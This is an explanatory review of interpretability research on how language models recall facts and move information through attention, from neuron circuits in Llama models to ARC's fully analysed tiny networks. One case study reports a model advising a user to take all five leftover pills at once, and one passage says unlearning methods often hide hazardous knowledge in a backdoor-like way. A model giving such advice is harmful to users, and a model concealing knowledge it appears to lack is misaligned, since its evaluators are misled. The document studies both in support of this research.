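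The connections are harder to reduce than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues removed the weakest connections and measured the faithfulness of what remained. They needed to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80%. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need about 280 hours to look through the connections for one grammatical choice.

### From Dallas to Austin

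For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues had no paired sentence to compare against, so they traced the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of it. This method works for any prompt, but it can miss important neurons. For example, if "Austin" and "Texas" are both among the five, a neuron that raises the logit for "Austin" by 1 and lowers the logit for "Texas" by 1 scores zero, although it could determine which of them is higher.

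The researchers also removed 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits. These neurons appeared in every dataset and at many tokens, so they didn't seem specific to any task. Removing them is a reasonable way to make a graph easier to read, but a complete explanation would have to include what these neurons do.

This left 257 neurons. From these, the researchers picked 23 whose descriptions in Transluce's catalogue looked especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

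| Group | Neurons | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | None given |
| Say a capital | 4 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

The names partly reflect what the neurons do on this prompt. Neither "Dallas" neuron is specific to Dallas, and one of the "say Austin" neurons seems to deal with spelling or sound.

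The researchers tested the groups by steering them, which means multiplying their activations by a chosen number, here between −4 and 4. A multiplier of 0 switches a group off, and a negative one reverses its effect. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fit their names. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still output a state capital, but for a different state. This is good evidence for the two-step account, because if the model relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, suppressing "Texas" would not obviously produce another state's capital.

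Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. Perhaps the model doesn't need the word "state" to get from Dallas to Texas, or other neurons among the 257 carry the same information. The neurons in the group may also have suitable descriptions but little effect on the answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The five successes are somewhat less impressive than they sound, because the researchers chose a multiplier for each group, and reversing a group at four times its normal strength takes the model far outside its usual range.

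In a narrower test, Arora and colleagues varied the activation of only neuron 8079 in layer 23, from zero to twice its normal value, on all 50 questions in their dataset. This neuron scored highest in the "say a capital" group. According to its description, it activates on the word "is" in text about state capitals. On most of the questions, changing its activation could make the model name the state instead of its capital, for example "Texas" instead of "Austin". It is surprising that a single neuron can have this effect on so many questions. The result also supports the two-step account, since the model appears to have the state available as an answer when the second step fails.

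The six groups match those that *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) had found for the same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. The paper's attribution graphs use the dictionary entries of a cross-layer transcoder instead of neurons. Each entry reads the stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones, so one entry can replace a chain of neurons that pass along the same information. Like other circuits built from dictionary entries, these graphs need an error term, which a graph of neurons does not.

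The two models and two kinds of unit gave encouragingly similar results, but the comparison isn't independent, because Arora and colleagues knew the published groups when they sorted their 23 neurons. The Dallas question is also one of the cases that worked. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then the graphs captured a small part of what the model was doing. Arora and colleagues present four case studies of neuron graphs but no success rate, so it is unclear whether neurons would do better. Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to fully explain a model's mechanisms. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

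### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Picking 23 neurons by hand is slow, and it favours neurons that fit the researcher's expectations. The catalogue's descriptions can also be misleading about what a neuron does in a circuit. When Arora and colleagues traced sums in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that neuron 10436 in layer 28 matters almost only when the answer ends in 7. Its description mentions years such as 2017 or 1797 in discussions of US presidents, so someone searching the descriptions for arithmetic neurons would probably skip it.

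*ADAG* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. It starts from the same neuron graphs and calculates two profiles for each neuron on each prompt. The input profile gives the share of the neuron's activation that comes from each earlier token. The output profile gives how much the neuron adds to the logit of each likely next token.

The profiles can include effects that ordinary descriptions miss because those effects happen far away in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explain most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also tend to affect predictions at later tokens. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was active at a token before the one where the model made the prediction.

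ADAG groups two neurons if their input profiles and output profiles are both similar. It combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either one is low. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. This matters because neurons with similar inputs often have opposite effects, and grouping them would hide both effects. With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had completely opposite output profiles, compared with about 10% for a standard clustering method.

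However, the groups are not sharply separated. The 64 groups scored 0.19 on a common measure of how well clusters separate, which runs from −1 to 1. The researchers chose the number of groups themselves, and 16 groups scored 0.07, so there is little sign that the neurons fall naturally into any particular set of groups.

ADAG then describes each profile much as Transluce described neurons, keeping the best-scoring of 20 candidates. The comparison with human work used eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question. The automatic descriptions of inputs had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real profiles, against 0.78 for an expert's descriptions. For outputs, the average was 0.81 for the automatic descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The automatic system may have had an advantage unrelated to how clear its descriptions are to a human reader, because it had 20 attempts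 and the same Claude model both wrote the output descriptions and predicted the profiles from them.

On the capitals questions, ADAG reproduced the main result without anyone sorting neurons. The model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Switching off a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" group lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The system also found a group that works against southern capitals, and switching it off raised "Austin" slightly, to 98.4%. Switching off most of the other groups had little effect.

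Arora and colleagues then tried ADAG on a problem where nobody had worked out the circuit in advance. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sometimes gives dangerous advice to a user who complains of "ridiculous" answers, has five pills left over and is in a hurry. In one reply, it recommended taking all five at once. The researchers traced 150 or so variants of the prompt, sorted the neurons into 20 groups and steered each group on the original prompt. Without steering, 28% of the answers were harmful by their measure. Five groups had these effects:

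| Automatic label | Neurons | Harmful answers with the group off | Harmful answers with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The first two results make sense. The "pills safety redirect" group responds to the word "pills" and seems to steer the model towards caution, while the second group responds to "ridiculous" and makes bad advice more likely. Across the variants of the prompt, harmful answers were less common when the first group was more active and more common when the second group was more active.

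The last two labels are poor guides to what happens when the groups are switched off. Switching off the "pills safety redirect" group eliminated harmful answers, although removing a group that deflects unsafe requests should produce more of them. Switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled their number. One likely reason is that ADAG traces only the first token of the reply, and a group's effect on that token need not match its effect on the advice that follows. Steering can also damage the model in general. With the "pills safety redirect" group off, 21% of the answers were incoherent, up from 5%. The labels are therefore best treated as suggestions for experiments, since it took steering to identify which groups affected the harmful answers.

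### Why one fact involves many neurons

Neuron 8079 affects the answers to most of the 50 capitals questions, so it can't be where the model stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. It seems to help determine what kind of answer the model gives. The model still stores the fact when it outputs "Texas" instead of "Austin".

Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. In their account, facts reach the output by several paths. The neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact, which for the capital of Texas might be Texan cities, southern states or state governments. This weakens one of the main arguments against studying neurons, that a fact spread over many of them could be impossible to read from any one.

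When many neurons contribute to an answer, removing one may not change it. Suppose that "Austin" leads the next-best answer by 6 logits and that 12 neurons each contribute 0.5 to that lead. Removing any one of them leaves a lead of 5.5, so the model still answers correctly. Someone who switched them off one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered, although together they supply the entire lead. So the fact that removing the "state" group in the Dallas experiment didn't change the answer is weak evidence that the group plays no part. Removing the "Dallas Texas" group in the ADAG experiment also left "Austin" as the most likely answer.

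A fact may not be stored in any single place, but researchers can recognise many of the neurons involved by what they represent. To explain how the model recalls the fact, they would also need to know how much each neuron contributes and which neurons can make up for the loss of others.

Editing a fact is harder still. If Texas moved its capital to Houston, an engineer would want the model to give the new answer however someone phrased the question, and to stop naming Austin when asked which cities are state capitals. Changing the "say Austin" neurons might suppress the word in sentences about a person called Austin. Changing the "Texas" neurons could affect all the model's other answers about Texas. An edit that works on one prompt may block only the path that prompt uses and leave other paths to the old answer open.

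Attempts to remove dangerous knowledge have run into a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information, and found that most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. They compared how some of these methods work to a backdoor, a hidden change in behaviour triggered by a particular kind of input. A model can therefore fail every question on a topic and still contain the answers, so wrong answers alone don't show that an edit has worked.

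There may also be less to understand about the last step of recall than about addition. A person who knows how to add can work out 164 from 77 and 87, but no one can work out from other facts about Texas that its capital is Austin, so the model has to store the pair in some form. Language models can even repeat random strings of characters from their training text, possibly without any meaningful intermediate features for researchers to find. In the worst case, the shortest accurate account of how a model recalls its facts would be a list of the facts and the weights that store them. Researchers could still explain how the model uses a fact after retrieving it, as they partly have in the Dallas experiments.

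### What an attribution graph takes for granted

For its four sentence templates, the agreement circuit meets the weakest of the five standards of understanding, which is explaining one behaviour. The Dallas circuit has not been shown to meet it, because Arora and colleagues tested the circuit by steering and did not report how well the model answers when only the 23 neurons, or only the 257, run normally. Steering shows that a group of neurons can influence the answer, but not that the groups together are enough to produce it.

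Even the full set of 257 neurons would explain the model's answer to only one question. RelP fixes the attention weights, gates and rescaling at the values they had on that prompt, so the scores for Dallas do not automatically apply to a question about Miami. The model may use many of the same neurons for other questions, as neuron 8079 suggests, but researchers have to trace each prompt to find out. ADAG reduces this work by combining the graphs for a whole set of questions. Researchers still have to choose the set, and a mechanism will not appear if the model doesn't use it for any of those questions.

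Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their main response is ADAG, which puts the neurons into labelled groups. Sixty-four labelled groups are much easier to read than hundreds of neurons. But each label describes the average of the profiles in its group, and averaging can remove the differences that explain why the model treats Dallas and Houston differently.

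The biggest omission is attention. The word "Dallas" appears several tokens before the answer, and only attention heads can carry information about it to the token where the model predicts "Austin". In these graphs, the heads are just fixed weights in the connections between neurons. A graph can therefore show that a neuron active at "Dallas" influenced one at the end of the prompt, but not why a head attended to "Dallas".

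## How attention heads move information between words

Explaining any of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 attention heads requires knowing which earlier tokens it attends to and what it copies from them. A head uses different weights for each, so researchers can understand one without understanding the other.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

The query and key matrices control where a head attends. Apart from a rescaling step, the score that a head gives to an earlier token is

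score = xᵀWy / √128

where x is the stream at the current token, y is the stream at the earlier token and W combines the two matrices. Llama models also rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so W changes with the distance between the tokens.

The value and output matrices control what the head copies from y. A neuron always adds the same direction, in varying amounts, but a head can add any combination of up to 128 directions. This makes a head much harder to describe. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also gives the head room for several jobs. A head with three jobs can write a different direction for each, so later layers can tell them apart. Later layers would need other neurons to distinguish three jobs done by a single neuron, since they all add the same direction.

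### How two heads continue a repeated pattern

The two heads that complete "Mr D" as "Mr Dursley" work in sequence, and researchers call the later one an induction head. If the text runs A B … A, the earlier head records at B's position that the previous token was A. At the second A, the later head's query matches the key at B, which contains this information, so the head attends to B and raises B's logit.

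Suppose the later head can attend to ten tokens and gives B a score of 8 and the others 0. Softmax then gives B 99.7% of the attention. If someone ablates the earlier head, B's score also falls to 0 and each token gets 10%. The later head can no longer single out B, even though its weights haven't changed. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces this circuit in a transformer with only two layers, where it is relatively easy to follow.

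In larger networks, several heads contribute to induction. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) ablated each of the 144 heads in Pythia-160M and measured the effect on induction, excluding effects that passed through other heads. Five heads had noticeably larger effects than the rest, with the most important scoring 4.00 and the next 0.89.

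The matching is also less literal in larger models. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Heads copied "Aunt" to the first "Sally" mainly because they matched a first name with a title before it. At the second "Aunt", later heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. Removing the feature for names of aunts or uncles from the keys made Haiku predict generic names for aunts instead of "Sally".

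They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the heads to get this effect, but on fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention weights fixed. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", another in a later layer starts. Ablating heads one at a time can therefore make each one look unimportant, as with the neurons that help recall a fact.

Luger and colleagues found even looser matches in the same model. One head attends from "gleam" in a poem to the line break after "dream". Like an ordinary induction head, it copies the line break, but it matches sounds instead of tokens. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

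### What single heads do

Researchers often name a head after the task in which they found it. Retrieval heads fetch relevant information from far back in a long text, and function-vector heads carry information about a task shown by a few examples in the prompt. These names can be misleading, because a head may do something else on other text.

Luger and colleagues studied a head in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring line length. On a broad sample of text, the head showed three unrelated behaviors: it attended from one line break to the previous one, from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from the last three digits of a year to the initial "1". The head attended strongly to the "1" for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones, which the researchers discovered only by trying every year in the same sentence.

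Another head responds to items that don't belong in a set. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the others. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities have an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head's query and key matrices are applied, that similarity is −0.47, while the similarity between a country and cities elsewhere is close to zero.

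This account of the mechanism is precise, but it explains only part of what the head does on ordinary text. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an "a" with no visible connection to it in the text. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that attention patterns can mislead, and consider single heads no easier to interpret than single neurons.

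Experiments by Nikankin and colleagues identified roles in addition for six of Llama 3 8B's 1,024 attention heads (0.6%) and roles in multiplication for 20 (2%). These figures don't measure the share of heads that people understand, because the experiments covered only arithmetic and the same heads may do other things in other tasks. An earlier attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2 failed for more than 90% of them, according to He and colleagues.

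Candidate heads are now much easier to look for. In June 2026, Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability data, made more than 36,000 heads from 37 models available to browse. Users can download measurements and sample texts, but they still have to work out what a head does and test their explanation.

### What frozen attention hides

Circuit methods such as RelP hold attention weights constant so that a head's output is a plain sum of contributions from earlier tokens, which makes it easy to divide the credit among them. If the weights can change, a higher score for one token reduces the attention on all the others, and the contributions no longer add up so simply.

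This omission is a serious problem when choosing the right token is the difficult part of the task. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to say when the Second World War ended and could choose between (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph showed a direct connection from the "B" in the list to the answer "B". This connection is real but explains almost nothing, since one would expect a similar one if the model had picked B at random. Kamath and colleagues write that for many prompts, the missing information makes such graphs useless.

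Their remedy is to break down the attention score itself. With a sparse autoencoder, they write the stream at the current token as a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … and the stream at the earlier token as b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …, where each v is the direction of a feature. The score is then a sum over all pairs of features:

score = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ × (vᵢᵀWvⱼ) / √128

plus terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. If "yellow" has strength 2 at the current token, "banana" has strength 3 at an earlier one and the head's weights give this pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

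For the question about the war, the important heads matched a "correct answer" feature at option B with features at the end of the prompt that indicate that a multiple-choice answer is needed. The researchers tested this explanation by moving the "correct answer" feature between options, and the results supported it. They could not fully trace how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because the error terms hid the relevant inputs coming from other tokens.

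The method also revealed a mechanism that a graph with frozen attention would not show. When asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku uses some heads that attend from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and others that do so if they don't. The colour receives similar information from "banana" in both cases, but through different heads, and the older graphs added all the heads together. When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", and the researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the correct sum and then compares it with the one given.

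*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) turns similar pairs into readable rules. A rule might be that if feature a occurs earlier in the text and feature b is present now, some output feature becomes more or less likely. A head's output is a weighted sum of many such rules.

These methods explain scores better than attention weights. A token can have a high score and still get little attention because another token's score is higher. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the scores for every token, but they have no automatic way to find which competing tokens mattered. They also developed the method on a commercial model, using a dictionary that outside researchers don't have.

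### Dividing heads into smaller units

If one head does several jobs, or several heads share one job, whole heads may be the wrong units to describe. The idea that a model spreads its units of attention over several heads is called attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe several attempts at Anthropic to find better units. They first trained a layer with many simple heads to imitate a real attention layer. Some of the new heads were readable, but the researchers could not solve some training problems. They then built multi-token transcoders, which keep the original attention weights and learn what information to move and through which mixture of heads. When they restricted each transcoder entry to a single head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active entries to reach the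 same accuracy. This is evidence for attention superposition, but the transcoders cannot explain the attention weights because they reuse the original ones.

Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the weights from simple pairs of query and key features, but struggled to get the error below about 25% with a reasonable number of active pairs. About 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction's accuracy, and adding more barely helped.

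He and colleagues, from the group that built Llama Scope, got further with low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, which learns its own attention weights. They trained it on every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using 800 million tokens or fewer. In each layer, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads with about 32,000 smaller ones, and only the 128 most active contribute at each token. Each small head adds only one direction to the stream, much like a neuron or a dictionary entry. Lorsa has 512 million parameters per layer, or about 16 billion in total, twice as many as Llama 3.1 8B itself.

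Six Lorsa heads carry the two numbers in "36+62=" to the last token:

| Number | Layer | What the head responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | First number from 27 to 43 |
| 36 | 16 | First number ends in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 36 | 16 | First number ends in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 15 | Second number ends in 2 |
| 62 | 15 | Second number from 55 to 99 |
| 62 | 15 | Second number from 38 to 63 |

Only 36 fits the first three descriptions, and only 62 fits the last three. The layers also match those in Llama 3 8B, where Nikankin and colleagues found that a head in layer 16 copies the first number and one in layer 15 copies the second. Lorsa seems to split that copying into rules like those the MLP neurons follow. The agreement is encouraging because the two groups used different methods and slightly different models.

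In other Lorsa heads in Llama 3.1 8B, all the later tokens in a sentence attend to words on one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction. He and colleagues hypothesise that these heads keep the topic available and so favour vocabulary that suits it.

Lorsa generally reproduces a layer's output less accurately than a sparse autoencoder does. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the autoencoder receives the output it has to reconstruct, while Lorsa has to predict it from the layer's input. Their errors also follow similar patterns, so both may be missing the same things. Most of Lorsa's many heads were inactive, which wastes much of its size. In automatic tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as easy to describe as autoencoder entries. Lorsa won six comparisons, lost three and tied 15.

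A more basic problem is that Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. Each group of 128 Lorsa heads shares queries and keys as long as those of an original head, and performance fell sharply when He and colleagues shortened them. In early attempts, the researchers also failed to find Lorsa heads that work in sequence, like the two in the induction circuit, although they recovered that circuit in a two-layer transformer.

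It is also unclear whether Lorsa heads are the model's natural units. In Pythia-160M, about half came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more. He et al. take this as evidence of attention superposition. A year later, Luger et al. suspect that attention superposition exists but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They also object that a head that copies many kinds of information may be doing a single job, which Lorsa would split among many heads because each Lorsa head can add only one direction.

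### Replacing attention and MLPs together

Lorsa can replace attention while transcoders replace the MLPs. OpenMOSS, the research group behind Lorsa, calls the combination a complete replacement model. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced a public tool that uses such a model to draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a fifth the size of Llama 3 8B. The tool's graph of the Dallas question includes both attention units and transcoder entries, and users can see which pairs of features made each unit attend where it did.

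"Complete" refers to the types of component the method covers, not how accurately it imitates them. The announcement does not report the model's loss with all the replacements in place, which is the kind of figure Leo Gao's replacement test requires.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) does report such a figure for GPT-2 Small. The method replaces all 48 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers with products of matrices that are mostly zeros. This leaves 26.8 million active weights, about a third as many as in the original matrices. Small errors accumulated from layer to layer, and the loss on new text was 3.90. The researchers then adjusted the remaining weights without adding any connections, which lowered the loss to 3.44. With this lower loss, the model typically gives the correct next token about 58% more probability than it did before the adjustment.

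Training a similarly sparse model from scratch with other researchers' method gave a loss of 3.45 but took 140 times as much text. But matching another sparse model is easier than matching GPT-2 itself. The adjustment also involved further training, which could have changed how the network does some tasks, so the final network is no longer just a rewritten GPT-2.

The researchers also looked for circuits for four tasks. In the model trained from scratch, ablating the circuit for two of the tasks barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits were incomplete. In the converted GPT-2, ablating the circuit damaged performance on all four tasks. Such circuits are easier to trace because they have fewer connections, but the method does not explain what each connection means, and the attention weights still depend on competition between all the tokens in the text.

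## The largest networks that have been fully explained

No account of Llama 3 8B covers the whole model. Researchers attempting a complete explanation have had to use far smaller networks. ARC's standard requires people to derive a network's accuracy from its weights. The largest network that ARC "more-or-less" fully understands by this standard has 32 parameters. ARC also put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters, but failed.

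Both networks belong to AlgZoo, the collection that ARC released in January 2026 during a debate about whether interpretability should aim for full understanding or for immediate uses. ARC argues that researchers have spent too much time partly understanding very complex models and too little time fully understanding slightly complex ones.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC has spent longest on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.5, 2.0, 1.0, the answer is the third position. The numbers come from a standard normal distribution, so most lie between −2 and 2.

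Each network is recurrent, which means that it reads one number at a time and updates a small memory. The memory consists of d hidden neurons, and at each step the network computes

new memory = ReLU(A × old memory + b × latest number)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, A is a table of d × d weights and b is a list of d weights. After the last of the n numbers, a table C of n × d weights turns the memory into one score per position, and the highest score is the network's answer. The total number of parameters is therefore d + d² + nd.

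| Hidden neurons (d) | Numbers in sequence (n) | Parameters | Accuracy | Does ARC fully understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | Over 99.99% | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | No |

### A network with ten parameters

When there are only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of this network by hand, using only weights of 1 and −1. Suppose the numbers are 3 and 1. After the network reads the 3, its memory is (3, 0). When it reads the 1, the first neuron computes −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second computes 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The output table gives the first position a score of −2 and the second a score of 2, so the network correctly picks the second position. For any numbers x and y, the second score minus the first is 2(x − y), which is positive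 exactly when y is smaller.

The trained network has the same pattern of plus and minus signs but less tidy values. The difference between its scores is a·x − c·y, where a and c are positive numbers that depend on which neurons are active. In four of the six possible cases, knowing which of a and c is larger is enough to show that the network answers correctly. The other two cases include the pairs in which x and y are almost equal, and there the network is reliable only if a and c are almost equal too. ARC found that they differ by about 1 part in 2,048.

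This is enough to work out the accuracy. If each pair is a point on a plane, the correct boundary between the two answers is the line x = y. The network's boundary is tilted by about 1/4,096 of a radian on each side of the centre. Pairs from a normal distribution are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is the share of the full circle that falls between the two boundaries:

2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

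The measured error rate is very close to the derived one. Estimating it as precisely by running the network would take tens of thousands of random pairs, while the derivation takes only a handful of calculations.

### Counting the bits

ARC uses surprise accounting to decide whether this amounts to full understanding. A coin landing heads carries 1 bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of 1 in 2,048 carries 11. ARC counts 10 bits for the signs of the ten weights and 4 for whether each weight in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size. Comparing a and c in the four easy cases adds another 4 bits, and the two near-equalities add 22. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left to explain. ARC argues, without measuring it, that this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

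ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) has an example in which the total falls as the explanation improves. A circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has eight true-or-false inputs, and it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, each TRUE is as surprising as a coin toss. Someone then notices three things about the circuit, one after another:

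| What the explanation includes | Bits in the explanation | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three times in four | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total by itself. Together with the last observation, though, it shows that one half of the circuit always computes the opposite of the other, and "something or its opposite" is always true.

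The totals depend on which alternatives one considers possible. Counting 1 bit for the OR gate assumes that it could only have been an AND or an OR. With eight possible types of gate, the count would be 3 bits. This makes it hard to say exactly when an explanation of a real network is complete.

Surprise accounting treats memorised facts, such as state capitals, sensibly. ARC accepts a lookup table as their explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

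### From 32 parameters to 432

For the network with 32 parameters, ARC could no longer check every case. It used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several similar cases with one check. This produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which needed different amounts of computing. Both were roughly as efficient as random sampling. ARC also used what it had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, compared with 98.5% for the trained one.

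With 432 parameters, ARC looked for recognisable quantities in the memory instead. It found that neurons 2 and 4 work together to keep track of the largest number so far. With slightly idealised weights, they behave like this:

| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Neuron 2 holds the previous maximum, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Neuron 7 computes how far the latest number falls below the maximum. Neurons 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but each leaves one recent number out of the maximum. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful because leaving out the largest number lowers the maximum to the second-largest, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it.

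ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and gets 99% of sequences right. It needs 22 hidden neurons, and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network cannot be a copy of this design. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to neurons in the design. Its descriptions of the five neurons it understands are approximate, and it has not explained how the errors in those descriptions add up. The other 11 neurons mostly have many strong connections, which makes it difficult to study a few of them in isolation.

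ARC therefore has no adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. It uses random sampling as the benchmark, which is hard to beat. Running the network on 1,000 random sequences would typically estimate its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points of the true 95.3%, and 100,000 sequences would reduce the error to about 0.07 points. ARC has challenged other researchers to find a method that does at least as well with the same amount of computing. To rule out lucky guesses, the method has to work on average over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

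The estimate also has to be "mechanistic", a word that ARC admits it cannot define formally. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates it with a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average output. Suppose the network has about a million possible inputs and a rough analysis of its weights predicts an average of 0. A mechanistic method would then raise the estimate only to about 0.0001, because it corrects the prediction for those 100 inputs but doesn't assume that the others are similar. To reach an estimate of 1, it would need an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

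In *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, a reply to ARC's post, one reader studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. The input that these neurons receive from the memory closely fitted a formula based on the largest number so far, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared (R² = 0.992). The reader had not looked at ten of the other neurons and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

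Another reader in the same thread set all but the two largest numbers in each sequence to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that interference from the other eight numbers causes its mistakes. The reader also found that the pattern of active neurons after a large number is quite stable. With the pattern fixed, the remaining steps are linear and can be combined into one table of weights for each pair of positions. But this describes the easy sequences, on which the network makes no mistakes. When asked whether the argument could be turned into an estimate of the accuracy, the reader posted further work but was not sure it did what was asked.

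### Modular addition and groups

Some earlier explanations covered larger networks than ARC's but did not have to meet the same standard. The best-known is of modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a one-layer transformer trained only on this task and concluded that it represents numbers as angles on a circle and adds the angles. This method became known as the Clock algorithm, and Kantamneni and Tegmark later looked for it in larger models. Also in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that similar networks can learn a different method, averaging two positions on the circle instead of adding the angles. An explanation of one trained network may therefore be wrong for another that gives the same answers.

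Researchers then moved on to group operations, a broader class that includes modular addition. In one such task, the network receives two shuffles of five cards and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that networks do this by representing each shuffle as a small table of numbers and multiplying the tables, much as the Clock algorithm adds angles. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued instead that the neurons sort shuffles into classes and narrow down the answer by elimination. Both teams had experimental evidence, so the usual tests did not settle which explanation was right or whether either was complete.

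ARC mentions this work as a serious attempt at full understanding but doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks by ARC's standard. That standard requires deriving how often a particular set of weights carries out an algorithm correctly, not just describing the algorithm.

### Turning explanations into proofs

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others tested explanations of a network by using them to prove guarantees about it. They trained a small transformer to output the largest of several numbers, then wrote several formal proofs that its accuracy was at least a certain value. One proof checks every input. This gives the exact accuracy but is very long, since even four numbers from 1 to 64 allow almost 17 million inputs. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% requires no analysis, but it is useless. Proofs that use the network's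 structure are much shorter than a full check and still guarantee a useful minimum accuracy. The length of a proof for a given guarantee is therefore a measure of how well the network is understood, with shorter proofs reflecting better understanding.

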